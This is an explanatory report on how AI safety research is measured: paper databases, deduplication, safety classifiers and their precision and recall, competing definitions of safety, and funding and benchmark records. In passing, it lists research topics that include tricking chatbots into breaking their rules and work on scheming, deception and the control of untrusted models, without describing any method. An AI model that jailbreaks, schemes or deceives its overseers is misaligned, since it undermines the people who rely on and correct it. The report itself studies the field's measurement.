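# Data sources for measuring AI safety research, funding and benchmark results

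## Papers, money and test scores as measures of AI safety work

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Nobody can observe the amount of this research directly, so measuring it means counting papers, adding up funding or collecting AI models' scores on safety tests. Each method relies on a database whose builders chose what to include.

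Published estimates of safety's share of AI research can differ widely. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that safety makes up about 2% of all AI research, based on data to the end of 2023. A public tracker of conference papers gives a share of 8.3% for papers accepted by leading machine learning conferences in 2026. Both figures can be right because they differ in the collection of papers, the definition of safety research, the period, and the total used to calculate the share. For the same reason, they are not evidence that safety's share quadrupled in about three years.

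### What each measure stands for

A count of papers is a proxy for public research activity, and its main merit is that it goes back a long way. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses publications as a signal of activity because the same method works year after year, though its editors add that publication volume "is not a measure of research quality". Papers also name their authors and usually the authors' employers, so a count can be split by country or company, but people tend to read too much into these comparisons. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends, calls publications a "single, incomplete indicator" and advises against using them alone to decide which country or organisation is ahead.

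Grants measure an input to research, showing what a funder thought worth paying for a year or more before any paper appears. Money is a poor unit of research, though, because the same sum might pay one theorist's salary for a year or fund a few large computing runs. Grant records also cover different stages of the funding process. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a procedure in which a group of recommenders score applications, adjust their scores in discussion, and leave the funder to settle the "final intended grant amounts". Those amounts indicate the funder's priorities before the money is paid and the work is done.

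Unlike papers and funding, benchmark results describe AI models, not the effort people put into making them safe. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score shows how one version of a model, run in a particular way, did on that set. Readers can compare models from several developers if the developers run the same benchmark in the same way. Stanford HAI finds that developers do this routinely for capability but inconsistently for safety. A company can double its safety staff without changing any score, and a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

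### What none of the three records

The first gap is unpublished work. ETO says that military and commercial research may never appear in open sources, or may never be written up at all, and that it cannot know how much of this research exists. The problem is worse for AI safety than for most fields, because the companies that build the most capable models also do safety work on them in-house. Stanford HAI notes that these companies run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but seldom disclose results on benchmarks that outsiders could compare. An empty cell in a table of safety scores therefore means that the developer disclosed no result, though it may have run tests internally. Foundations' grant lists also leave out the salaries that companies pay their own safety researchers.

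The data also don't measure quality. Citations are the usual substitute, and ETO reports an average of 28 for a safety article against 16 for an AI article in general. But a citation shows only that another author mentioned the paper, perhaps because it supplied a dataset, a popular method or a mistake to correct. Citations also take years to accumulate, so Stanford HAI warns that its list of the 100 most-cited AI papers can change. Grant size is no better a guide to quality, because the funder sets it before seeing the results.

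Most people who quote these figures care about the research's effect on risk, but measuring that would require knowing what would have happened without the research. The closest measure in the AI Index is a count of incidents, which is a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An OECD monitor that uses software to scan news reports in many languages found 435 in January 2026 alone. Both methods are sensible, yet the second found more incidents in one month than the first recorded in all of 2025. Both count reported harms, which could rise with wider use of AI even if every individual system were getting safer, and neither includes the accidents that safety research prevented.

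### Who produces the figures and who uses them

ETO, part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes itself as a free public platform, launched in 2022, that builds on CSET's data. Of its tools, the *Research Almanac* is the one with a page on AI safety papers. Stanford HAI publishes the AI Index, now in its ninth edition, which covers topics from patents to public opinion and discusses safety in part of one chapter. Funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), publish grant databases and announcements. Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena publish comparisons of models, although according to Stanford HAI the vast majority of these evaluations concern reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. Commercial vendors supply much of the remaining data. Quid,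 Lightcast, LinkedIn, Zeki and McKinsey all contributed data to the 2026 AI Index.

Few of these producers are wholly independent of the AI industry. Stanford HAI notes that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the data, and presents the AI Index as the independent alternative, but the Index's steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Such ties are a reason to examine how the numbers were produced, though they do not make the numbers wrong.

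Stanford HAI says that governments, research institutions and companies rely on its report, and that journalists and academics cite it. These readers use such figures for different decisions. An official may want to know whether safety research needs more public money, or whether another country is getting further ahead. A foundation looks for neglected topics, where a little money would achieve a lot, and so does a researcher choosing a subject. A company choosing between two models may compare their safety scores.

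The same error hurts some of these people more than others. A foundation looking for neglected topics suffers most from papers the count missed, because a topic can look empty when its papers use unfamiliar words. An official comparing this year with last year can tolerate missed papers if the method misses the same proportion each year.

### The terms

A corpus is the full collection of papers that someone counts from. ETO's Merged Academic Corpus has over 280 million articles. Coverage is the part of the real activity that a source records, and even a corpus this large has gaps. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it is missing non-public research, many papers in Chinese journals and an unknown portion of papers from the latest two years.

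Someone then has to pick out the safety papers. They have no standard label because, as ETO notes, the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading repositories. Reading every paper is impractical. Searching for keywords is easy, but in *New features*, a post on its tools, ETO calls this approach brittle because it misses papers when the searcher forgets a word or researchers change their terms. That is why people use a classifier, a model or rule that labels each paper as AI safety research or not.

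Two numbers describe how well a classifier does. For example, human readers might judge that 10 out of 100 papers are about safety, while the classifier flags 12, 8 of them correctly.

| | Really about safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as safety | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged papers that are about safety, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of safety papers that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Wrongly flagged papers partly offset missed ones in the classifier's count, which always equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision. In this example, that is 10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.67, or 12 papers, a fifth more than the true count.

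Precision also depends on how rare safety papers are in the collection. Suppose the same classifier, which finds 80% of safety papers and wrongly flags 4 in every 90 of the others, is used on 1,000 papers of which only 20 are about safety. It finds 16 of them and wrongly flags about 44 of the remaining 980. Precision falls to 27%, and safety appears to make up 6% of the collection when the true share is 2%.

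ETO reports precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8% for its safety classifier. If those rates hold across the whole corpus, its count of safety papers is about 9% too high, which hardly matters for a figure as round as 2%. But precision over the whole corpus could be a good deal lower, because ETO drew part of its hand-labelled test material from safety-relevant conferences, workshops and repositories, where safety papers presumably make up much more than 2% of the total. The human labels are also uncertain. CSET researchers labelled 256 articles twice, and the two labels matched for 75% of them (the intercoder agreement).

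Calculating a share also requires a denominator, the total number of papers. For the conference tracker, this is easy to find because conferences publish lists of accepted papers. ETO's denominator is all English-language AI research in its corpus, which a second classifier identifies, so the 2% is one estimate divided by another. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) described an early version of this classifier, which learned from the subject tags that authors choose for their arXiv preprints. They reported F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between .75 and .86, while the classifier in the table above would get .73.

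Estimates of the total number of AI papers, the denominator for safety's share, differ by source. Stanford HAI, using the open database OpenAlex and its own classifier, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, the most of any year in its series. ETO has never limited its count to computer science. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, or roughly 10% of all English-language AI research. That implies some two million AI articles over six years, or about 330,000 a year. The same number of safety papers would therefore be a noticeably larger share of Stanford's total than of ETO's.

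The last term is edition, a dated version of a database or report, whose figures for past years may differ from those in earlier versions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022. A year later the count was about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Some of the difference is new research, but the way a database is built can also change between editions. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes a corpus of over 260 million publications from six databases, including Clarivate's Web of Science. The current documentation lists five sources and no longer includes Web of Science.

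The 2% therefore belongs to an edition that ETO has since replaced. On its current safety page, which covers 2019 to 2024, ETO credits authors at American organisations with 11,829 articles, which it calculates as 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles, or nearly 3% of two million AI articles. The 3% is calculated from rounded figures and is not an estimate that ETO has published, but it suggests that anyone who quotes the 2% should add "data to 2023".

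The first step in producing or judging a measure of AI safety research is to check the corpus, because a classifier can't find papers that the corpus lacks. The next steps are to define safety research and test the classifier. Trends, shares and credit to countries and organisations are meaningful only after that. Funding is counted separately. Philanthropic grants are easier to count because many funders publish them, and the main risk is counting the same dollar twice. Most totals for governments and companies are estimates. Benchmark results have to be collected before anyone can ask whether a safety score measures safety. The last step is to check figures based on closed data, which readers can't inspect because of a licence, a paywall or deliberate secrecy. ETO's own corpus is closed because it contains licensed data from commercial providers, and outsiders can see only what ETO's tools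 display.

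## Choosing a collection of papers to count

Whether technical AI safety research appears to have shrunk or grown between 2019 and 2020 depends on what one counts. For *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel compiled by hand a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did). The list had 73 technical papers for 2019 and 50 for 2020, a fall of nearly a third, from 17 organisations with an explicit interest in safety, including DeepMind and OpenAI. From all organisations, it had 92 and 82. When they included blog posts and other web content, the count rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel did not find a convincing reason for the fall, and they warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

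Someone counting safety papers can start from a general index of scholarly literature, a merger of several indexes, a preprint server, conference proceedings or a hand-built list like Riedel and Deibel's. General indexes cover all of science, so the user has to pick out the safety papers. A hand-built list avoids that work, but it contains only safety papers, so it can't provide the total needed to calculate their share of all research.

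### General indexes and arXiv

The Web of Science, which dates from 1964, and Elsevier's Scopus are commercial indexes whose staff choose which journals and conference series to include. This selection excludes a lot of low-quality work, but also most preprints and much work in languages other than English. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (Mongeon, Hare and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 95% of the Web of Science is in English, against 75% of OpenAlex. *The Science Data Lake* (Wilinski, 2026) describes Dimensions, a commercial database from 2018, as comprehensive but notes that its proprietary data make results hard to reproduce.

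OpenAlex is free and includes almost everything. It defines a work as "any sort of scholarly output", which includes datasets, books and dissertations. Its two most important sources are Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to papers, and the index that Microsoft used to run. Semantic Scholar is also open and leans towards computer science. It has about 231 million records, compared with OpenAlex's 479 million.

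Wilinski joined eight open sources by DOI and got 293 million distinct papers. OpenAlex had the widest coverage, with 99.7% of them, compared with 46% for Semantic Scholar, and 45% appeared only in OpenAlex. The method can't link papers without a DOI, which Wilinski estimates are 5–15% of papers, depending on field and period. Forum posts and many laboratory reports have no DOI.

A database's size is also a poor guide to how well it covers a particular institution. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026), which looked at top-tier journals, found more publications in Scopus than in OpenAlex in 39 of 43 fields. One likely reason is that OpenAlex often lacks authors' affiliations, so a paper can be in OpenAlex but missing from its university's total. Several of the studies cited by Mongeon and colleagues describe these missing affiliations.

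arXiv, the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use, is faster than any of these. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, note that such repositories are often the first outlet for AI safety research. The price is that nobody has reviewed the papers, and some of the growth on arXiv comes from researchers who used to publish elsewhere and now post there as well.

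### How often databases disagree about the same paper

Mongeon and colleagues searched OpenAlex for the DOIs of Web of Science records from 2021 to 2023. About one record in seven had no match, although OpenAlex had more than three times as many records for those years. They also compared how the two databases described the 6.6 million papers that matched.

Among the 5.9 million papers that both databases class as articles or reviews, the publication year differed for 8.1%, the number of authors for 1.2% and the language for 0.6%. Both years can be correct, since a journal may put an article online in December and print it in March. Differences in year mostly cancel out in a six-year total, but they distort comparisons between one year and the next more, especially if the two figures come from different databases.

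The databases also differ in which records they classify as articles or reviews. In the study's tables, 312,580 records (about 5%) are classified this way in only one of the two, and in 97% of those cases that database is OpenAlex. When the researchers checked a sample of these by hand, OpenAlex was wrong 93.5% of the time, mostly about editorials and book reviews. All these rates come from journals, so they may not hold for conference papers and preprints, where much machine learning research appears.

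Citation counts vary more between databases. Wilinski compared counts for 121 million papers that appear in both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a correlation of 0.76 and an average difference of about four citations. One paper had 257,887 citations in Semantic Scholar and none in OpenAlex. Both databases agree better with a third, SciSciNet, than with each other, but SciSciNet is a weak check on OpenAlex because it builds on OpenAlex's records. A list of "highly cited" safety papers is likely to change with the database used.

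Such differences can change a ranking even when the method stays the same. Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies publishes one version of its university ranking using Web of Science data and another using OpenAlex data. Mongeon and colleagues report that the same institutions lead both versions, but that their own university, Dalhousie, ranks 15th in Canada with Web of Science and 13th with OpenAlex.

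A database's contents can also change between editions. In November 2025, OpenAlex launched a rewrite called Walden and added 190 million works, including datasets and software (OpenAlex, 2025). In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) counted the records for publication years 2018 to 2024 in copies of OpenAlex from before and after the rewrite.

| Type of source | September 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
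| Journals | 37.2 million | 37.6 million | +1% |
| Repositories | 7.1 million | 45.4 million | +540% |
| Conferences | 1.33 million | 0.77 million | −42% |
| All records, including other types | 60.5 million | 107.2 million | +77% |

The change is serious for AI because so much of the field publishes at conferences and on preprint servers, though it would barely affect a history of medicine based on journals. Some of the missing conference records may only have moved to another category, since records with no source type rose by 4.7 million. OpenAlex was still making corrections in February 2026, when Priem (2026), in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*, announced that it had fixed the source label on 44 million works, many of which had carried the wrong repository or none. A figure that starts from OpenAlex, such as Stanford HAI's count of AI publications, therefore needs the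 date of the copy as well as the name of the database.

### ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, step by step

Merging several databases should fill the gaps in each. ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* (MAC), the source of the 2% estimate, combines The Lens, a commercial database, with arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. ETO adds new data every week. The five sources overlap heavily. Wilinski reports that Papers with Code, which links machine learning papers to their code, is no longer active, but its roughly half a million records were always a small part of the corpus.

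The next job is to remove duplicates, since the same paper may be on arXiv, in Semantic Scholar and in OpenAlex. ETO strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, then treats two records as one article if any of these rules applies:

- They match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI.
- They match on one of those four and also on the year or the authors' last names.
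- Their titles and abstracts have nearly identical simhash values (short fingerprints that change little when a text changes little), and the year is the same.

ETO chose these rules by testing variants on pairs of records that people had checked. It excludes from matching any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times, because such records are usually generic and cause false matches.

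The rules can still miss duplicates or merge different papers. Suppose a team posts a preprint in 2022 and publishes it in 2023 with a new title, a rewritten abstract and a few more references. The two records may share only the authors' names, which isn't enough for a match, so the paper counts twice. Two unrelated editorials called "AI safety" from the same year match on title and year, so they count as one. ETO adds that matching works less well when records are missing some of these fields, or when databases list an article's title in different languages.

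After merging, ETO gives each article the earliest year that any source lists. Riedel and Deibel instead date a preprint by its first appearance, then move it to the year of publication once a journal prints it. Their example is "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper available since at least 2017 that their database dates to 2020. Under their rule, the number of papers for a past year can fall over time, and the latest year looks busier than it was. If an article has several venues, ETO keeps the one whose name comes last in dictionary order, a choice it calls semi-arbitrary. A quarter of articles have no venue, so the MAC is a bad source for counting a single conference's papers for both reasons.

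#### What is missing

In the MAC, 51% of articles have no abstract. ETO's classifiers for AI and AI safety use titles and abstracts, so they must classify these articles from little more than the title. The 51% figure covers the whole corpus, including old articles and fields far from AI, so the share may be much smaller among recent AI papers.

ETO could not assign a country to 28% of distinct organisations. The share of papers affected could be very different, because an institute that appears once counts as much in that percentage as a university with thousands of papers. Also, 21% of articles have no author data. According to ETO, articles without affiliations stay in the Almanac's overall totals but may drop out of its figures for countries and organisations.

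ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be "materially incomplete". It adds the missing articles gradually, so a count for 2023 made in early 2024 will be lower than one made today using the same method.

#### The loss of Chinese sources

Earlier versions of the MAC covered Chinese journals better. ETO says that it and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to these sources because of Chinese policies. Because the corpus now has relatively few publications in Chinese, ETO limits the Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract.

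The Almanac's English filter excludes work written only in Chinese but keeps papers that Chinese teams publish at American conferences. ETO's lost access to Chinese journals still affects the count, because many of these journals print an English abstract above a Chinese text, and such articles would pass the filter if ETO could still obtain them. If a new edition shows fewer Chinese safety papers than an old one, the loss of a supplier could therefore be the whole reason. The effect on safety's share of all AI research is unclear, because the missing journals would have added to both the safety papers and the total.

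OpenAlex is not a ready substitute. In the records that Mongeon and colleagues matched, the Web of Science labelled 3,915 articles as being in Chinese, while OpenAlex labelled only 394. OpenAlex also labels some papers from CNKI, a large Chinese database, as English. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) checked the language of such papers by hand.

#### Comparing editions

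Two updates in ETO's change log matter for comparisons over time. In November 2023, ETO adopted new data sources and new classifiers for academic disciplines and fields, which led to a "major data update" to the Almanac, then six months old. In October 2025, ETO updated its sources again, along with its list of research fields and the model that matches affiliations to organisations.

The changes to research fields should not affect the safety count, because ETO identifies safety papers with a separate classifier. New sources can raise or lower the count directly. A new affiliation model moves papers between countries and organisations without changing the total. The 2019–2024 edition of the Almanac built on the October 2025 changes, so the rise from about 45,000 safety articles in the 2018–2023 edition to about 56,000 may include older articles that the previous edition lacked. OpenAlex's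 rewrite came a month after the last entry in the log, and some of its effects may also have reached the MAC through weekly imports. Growth calculations are safest when the counts for every year come from the same edition.

### Conference proceedings

Counting conference papers avoids most of these problems. Reviewers have read every paper, and the number of accepted papers serves as the denominator. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an unofficial tally, lists 19,809 submissions and 5,343 accepted papers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Anyone who repeats the count in ten years should get the same number of accepted papers, but this isn't guaranteed with OpenAlex.

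The tracker behind the 8.3% figure, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, uses every main-conference paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It finds 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2%, which implies a total of about 55,000. The tracker appeared in July 2026 and NeurIPS usually announces its decisions in September, so the 2026 figure presumably covers only ICLR and ICML.

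A main-conference list leaves out workshops, where researchers present early or specialised work. The ICLR's *Downloads 2026* page lists a workshop subtitled "Safety, Security, and Beyond" and another on fairness in alignment procedures. A main-conference list also leaves out preprints that were never accepted anywhere, company reports and blog posts. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, and omitting it is a problem for counting safety research because much of the work consists of building tests. Researchers seldom submit work on governance and forecasting to machine learning conferences.

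These gaps affect the trend as well as the level. If safety researchers who once wrote forum posts or workshop papers now submit to the main conferences, or if reviewers now like the subject more, safety's share of accepted papers will rise faster than the amount of safety research. These changes could explain part of the tracker's rise from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, but probably not all of it.

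### Hand-built lists

People can collect work that indexes miss, as Riedel and Deibel did for their database. About 360 of its items are formal research (papers, books and institutional reports) that the 17 safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, a group the compilers tried to cover almost completely. Another 570 or so items came from earlier years, other organisations and the web, with patchier coverage. The compilers included blog posts only if they judged them to be well known among safety researchers.

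Riedel and Deibel found papers by reading earlier reviews and by asking the organisations for lists, and almost all of the organisations replied. Both methods tend to miss recent papers, because reviews cannot mention papers that came later and organisations learn of their own staff's publications with a delay. This may account for some of the fall in 2020, though Riedel and Deibel point out that it would not explain why the number of papers on governance and strategy did not also fall.

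Coverage also depends on which missing papers readers report. In the comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader listed missing papers by several researchers. The reply was that they had been added, but that some would probably be removed at the next review because they focused too much on near-term problems. Anthropic was founded in 2021, too late to be among the 17 organisations, so the database is now mainly a record of the field up to 2020.

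The Alignment Research Dataset includes more kinds of source. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* describes how participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, collected the articles and then trained a classifier on them that could find relevant articles they had missed. The overview sorts the research into five clusters. One of these, "alignment foundations", contains most of what the authors consider seminal work in the field, and most of it appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site. Counting only journal and conference papers would make that line of research look almost inactive.

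The public copy, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, holds between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. Some are not research, such as YouTube playlists and pages from aisafety.info, a question-and-answer site for the public. Every entry has a title, authors, text, link and date, but the standard fields do not include employer or country, so splitting the collection by company would take a lot of extra work. The collection is useful for finding work that the indexes lack, but counting its entries as papers would be a mistake.

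### Two studies of the literature and where they looked

In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt to measure the field. They searched Scopus, the Web of Science and Google Scholar in January 2020 for work from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their search terms on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, then used the same terms in all three databases. They therefore measured precision only on Scopus, and they did not measure recall.

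The study gives no overall total, but 3,052 of the items it collected had the keyword "machine learning". The journals with the most technical safety articles were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249) and *IEEE Access* (237), neither of which a safety researcher would consider a main journal for the field. One of the searches was for "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence", which returns many applied papers whose researchers wanted a model they could understand. The study's main findings, that research rose sharply after 2015 and that interpretability contributed most to the growth, therefore describe a mixture of safety research and applied work. The study acknowledges that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, and that some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had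 decided not to publish most of their work.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023. They required a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". The search returned 2,666 papers. To catch important preprints, they added 117 papers by following citations outwards from 11 influential papers, a method called snowballing. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers.

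ETO's count for 2018 to 2023 is more than a hundred times as large, partly because it draws on a different collection of papers and partly because the screening differs. ETO uses software to label papers, while these two authors rejected any paper that was specific to one application or did not present a clear need for safe AI.

They conclude that AI safety is much broader than the prevention of existential catastrophe and continues a long tradition of safety engineering. The largest group of papers in their review deals with noisy data and outliers. The review is convincing evidence that researchers do such work and call it safety research. Its proportions are less convincing, because a search for "robust" in peer-reviewed indexes will turn up a lot of work on robustness and, as they acknowledge, the review omits the forums where people discuss existential risk. Riedel and Deibel's database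 has the opposite slant, because it leaves out most papers on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) unless concern about transformative AI motivated them. An estimate of how much of the field is about existential risk therefore depends heavily on which of the two collections is used.

### Which collection suits which question

| Question | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
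| What share of all AI research is about safety? | MAC or OpenAlex | Totals change between editions |
| Is safety gaining ground in mainstream machine learning? | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS proceedings | Researchers may have moved there from other outlets |
| What came out in the past few months? | arXiv | No peer review, and more people post there each year |
| What have reviewed studies found about a particular risk? | Scopus and the Web of Science | Preprints and company reports are missing |
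| What does a given safety organisation produce? | A hand-built list | Somebody has to keep it up to date |

The latest two years are best left out when answering the first question, whatever the database. Conference proceedings would give a more exact number, but it would measure only safety's share of the papers that three sets of reviewers accepted. The wider total matters more to an official deciding whether to fund more research.

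Current work on frontier safety is the hardest to count. This narrow part of the field deals with misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems, and much of the work appears on company websites and forums that the indexes don't cover. Riedel and Deibel's list stops at 2020. A reasonable approach is to start from arXiv, add papers from the publication pages of the main laboratories and institutes, add the better-known forum posts, and remove duplicates by hand. Papers and posts should have separate totals, because a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a paper.

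## Deciding which papers are about AI safety

The number of safety papers counted in a given corpus depends on the definition of safety research and on how accurately a person or program applies it. When two studies find different numbers of safety papers in the same conference proceedings, it can be hard to tell whether they used different definitions or one misclassified more papers.

### The broad definition

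ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world use. The concern is that a system in use may encounter data, demands or attacks that were absent from its training. The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and testing in real-world use.

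ETO made its definition of AI safety research "broad by design" to capture many plausible views of the field. It warns readers with a narrower interest, such as the long-term risks of more capable systems, that its figures may describe a different body of research.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue on principle for an even broader definition, which would include any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is biased hiring or a terrorist attack. One reason they give is that work on bias and privacy shares this aim with the field's standard topics, such as interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs) and human oversight. They also argue that a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts politicians consult, so defining the field narrowly could leave some harms unaddressed.

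Their definition would be hard to use for counting because it depends on a project's purpose, which is often unclear from the abstract. Researchers might make image recognition more robust to prevent accidents or to sell a better camera. ETO's labellers look at a paper's main subject instead. They leave out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and effects as indirect as AI destabilising a government. If they can't tell what an article is about, they reject it.

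The term "AI safety" has covered more than existential risk since at least 2016. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from that year on unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems in general. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* nevertheless describes the widening of the term as recent, and reports that some people in the field criticise it while others welcome it.

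### The narrow definition

The narrow definition, frontier safety, suits people who think the worst risks come from highly capable systems, such as misaligned AI that could end civilisation, and who want to know how much research addresses those risks. They will learn little from a total that includes thousands of papers on noisy images.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) aimed to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that AI companies would do anyway. It counted only papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, one was about building misaligned models to study them, and none was about risks from AI systems interacting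 with each other. A broad count could easily have hidden gaps like these. The set was also small enough for the three researchers to review each title and abstract themselves.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applies a narrow definition on a much larger scale. It defines safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva and Oduro chose this definition because it resembles the one leading AI companies use in their safety frameworks to determine which risks they must act on. They also put ordinary improvements in reliability in a separate class so that these wouldn't count as safety.

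The two definitions treat some common topics differently:

| Topic of the paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image classifier robust to noise | Safety | Reliability |
| Social bias in a language model | Safety | Ethics, unless the paper treats it as a frontier safety problem |
| Explaining a decision to the person it affects | Safety | Ethics |
| Tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules | Safety | Safety |
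| Privacy-preserving training | Usually not safety | Ethics |
| Policy on catastrophic risks from AI | Less likely to count | Safety |

As the last row shows, ETO's definition leaves out some frontier safety research, so subtracting the papers on bias and robustness from ETO's count is not enough to get a count of frontier safety papers.

The narrow definition also covers more than its wording suggests. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found. Only 28 papers out of 2,182 were mainly about the control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Many interpretability researchers would say their work helps with all of these, but a reader who takes "frontier safety" to mean direct work on catastrophes would count far fewer papers.

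### The objection that the narrow definition leaves out racial harm

Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition in order to criticise it. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. They argue that the scope of AI safety similarly determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Of their 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

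The paper concedes that it is "partly true by construction" that race research counts as ethics, since its own rules put most work on social bias in the ethics class. It therefore offers three measures that it describes as independent of those rules. But one of them, how often safety papers mention race, is not independent, because the rules remove papers on bias from the safety class, and those are the papers most likely to mention race.

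Their evidence on vocabulary and venues is better. Across both classes, they found 254 papers that focus on race, and only three describe the harm in the language of safety. Over half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the papers in the study. Even papers showing that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English present this as an ethics problem, though one could easily call it a failure of a safety measure.

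Researchers who study racial harm seldom call it safety, and they mostly publish in different places from researchers who describe their work as safety. Counting papers can't settle whether racial harm should be included, because that is a judgement about which harms belong together. Many of these papers would count under ETO's definition, but adopting it wouldn't change what the two groups call their work or where they publish.

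### Keywords

The easiest way to apply a definition of AI safety is to search papers for related terms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) did this as a first step in studying how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together. It started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms taken from surveys of the two fields. Some of the safety terms, such as "reward hacking", are rare outside AI safety, but others, such as "testing" and "validation", could appear in almost any machine learning paper.

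The lists were tested on 225 papers, a third about safety, a third about ethics and a third about neither. The safety list correctly flagged 90.7% of the safety papers and wrongly flagged 41.3% of the others (its false positive rate).

Both figures are poor estimates of how well the keywords worked on the whole collection. The safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords, so they were unusually likely to contain those keywords. The false positive rate looks too high, because only 13% of all NeurIPS papers matched any term on either list. The false positives probably include ethics papers that contained a safety term.

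Roytburg and Miller then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword. It kept 6,442, so counting every match would have nearly doubled their total. This step could remove wrong matches but could not recover papers that the keywords had missed.

It also kept 98% of the ICLR papers that had matched a keyword but only 53% of those from NeurIPS. The two conferences publish similar work, so the difference may well come from how the filters ran rather than from the papers.

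### A trained classifier

ETO needed a method that could handle its whole Merged Academic Corpus. It built one in five steps:

1. Staff gathered articles that might be about safety. Some came from AI research in general, and others from conferences, workshops and repositories with a connection to safety.
2. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers labelled 256 of these again, and the two labels matched for 75%.
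3. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles, then set aside 15% of the data for developing rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
4. It wrote 83 labelling rules, each of which votes on the articles it applies to. Of these, 69 look for words, patterns or dates, and 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development data.
5. Software combined the votes into a provisional label for each article, and a statistical model learned from those labels.

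The rules make up for the shortage of human labels. A person can label a few thousand articles, but a rule such as "the abstract mentions adversarial attacks" can vote on any number of them. On average, about five rules voted on each article in the development data, and their votes conflicted for roughly one article in ten.

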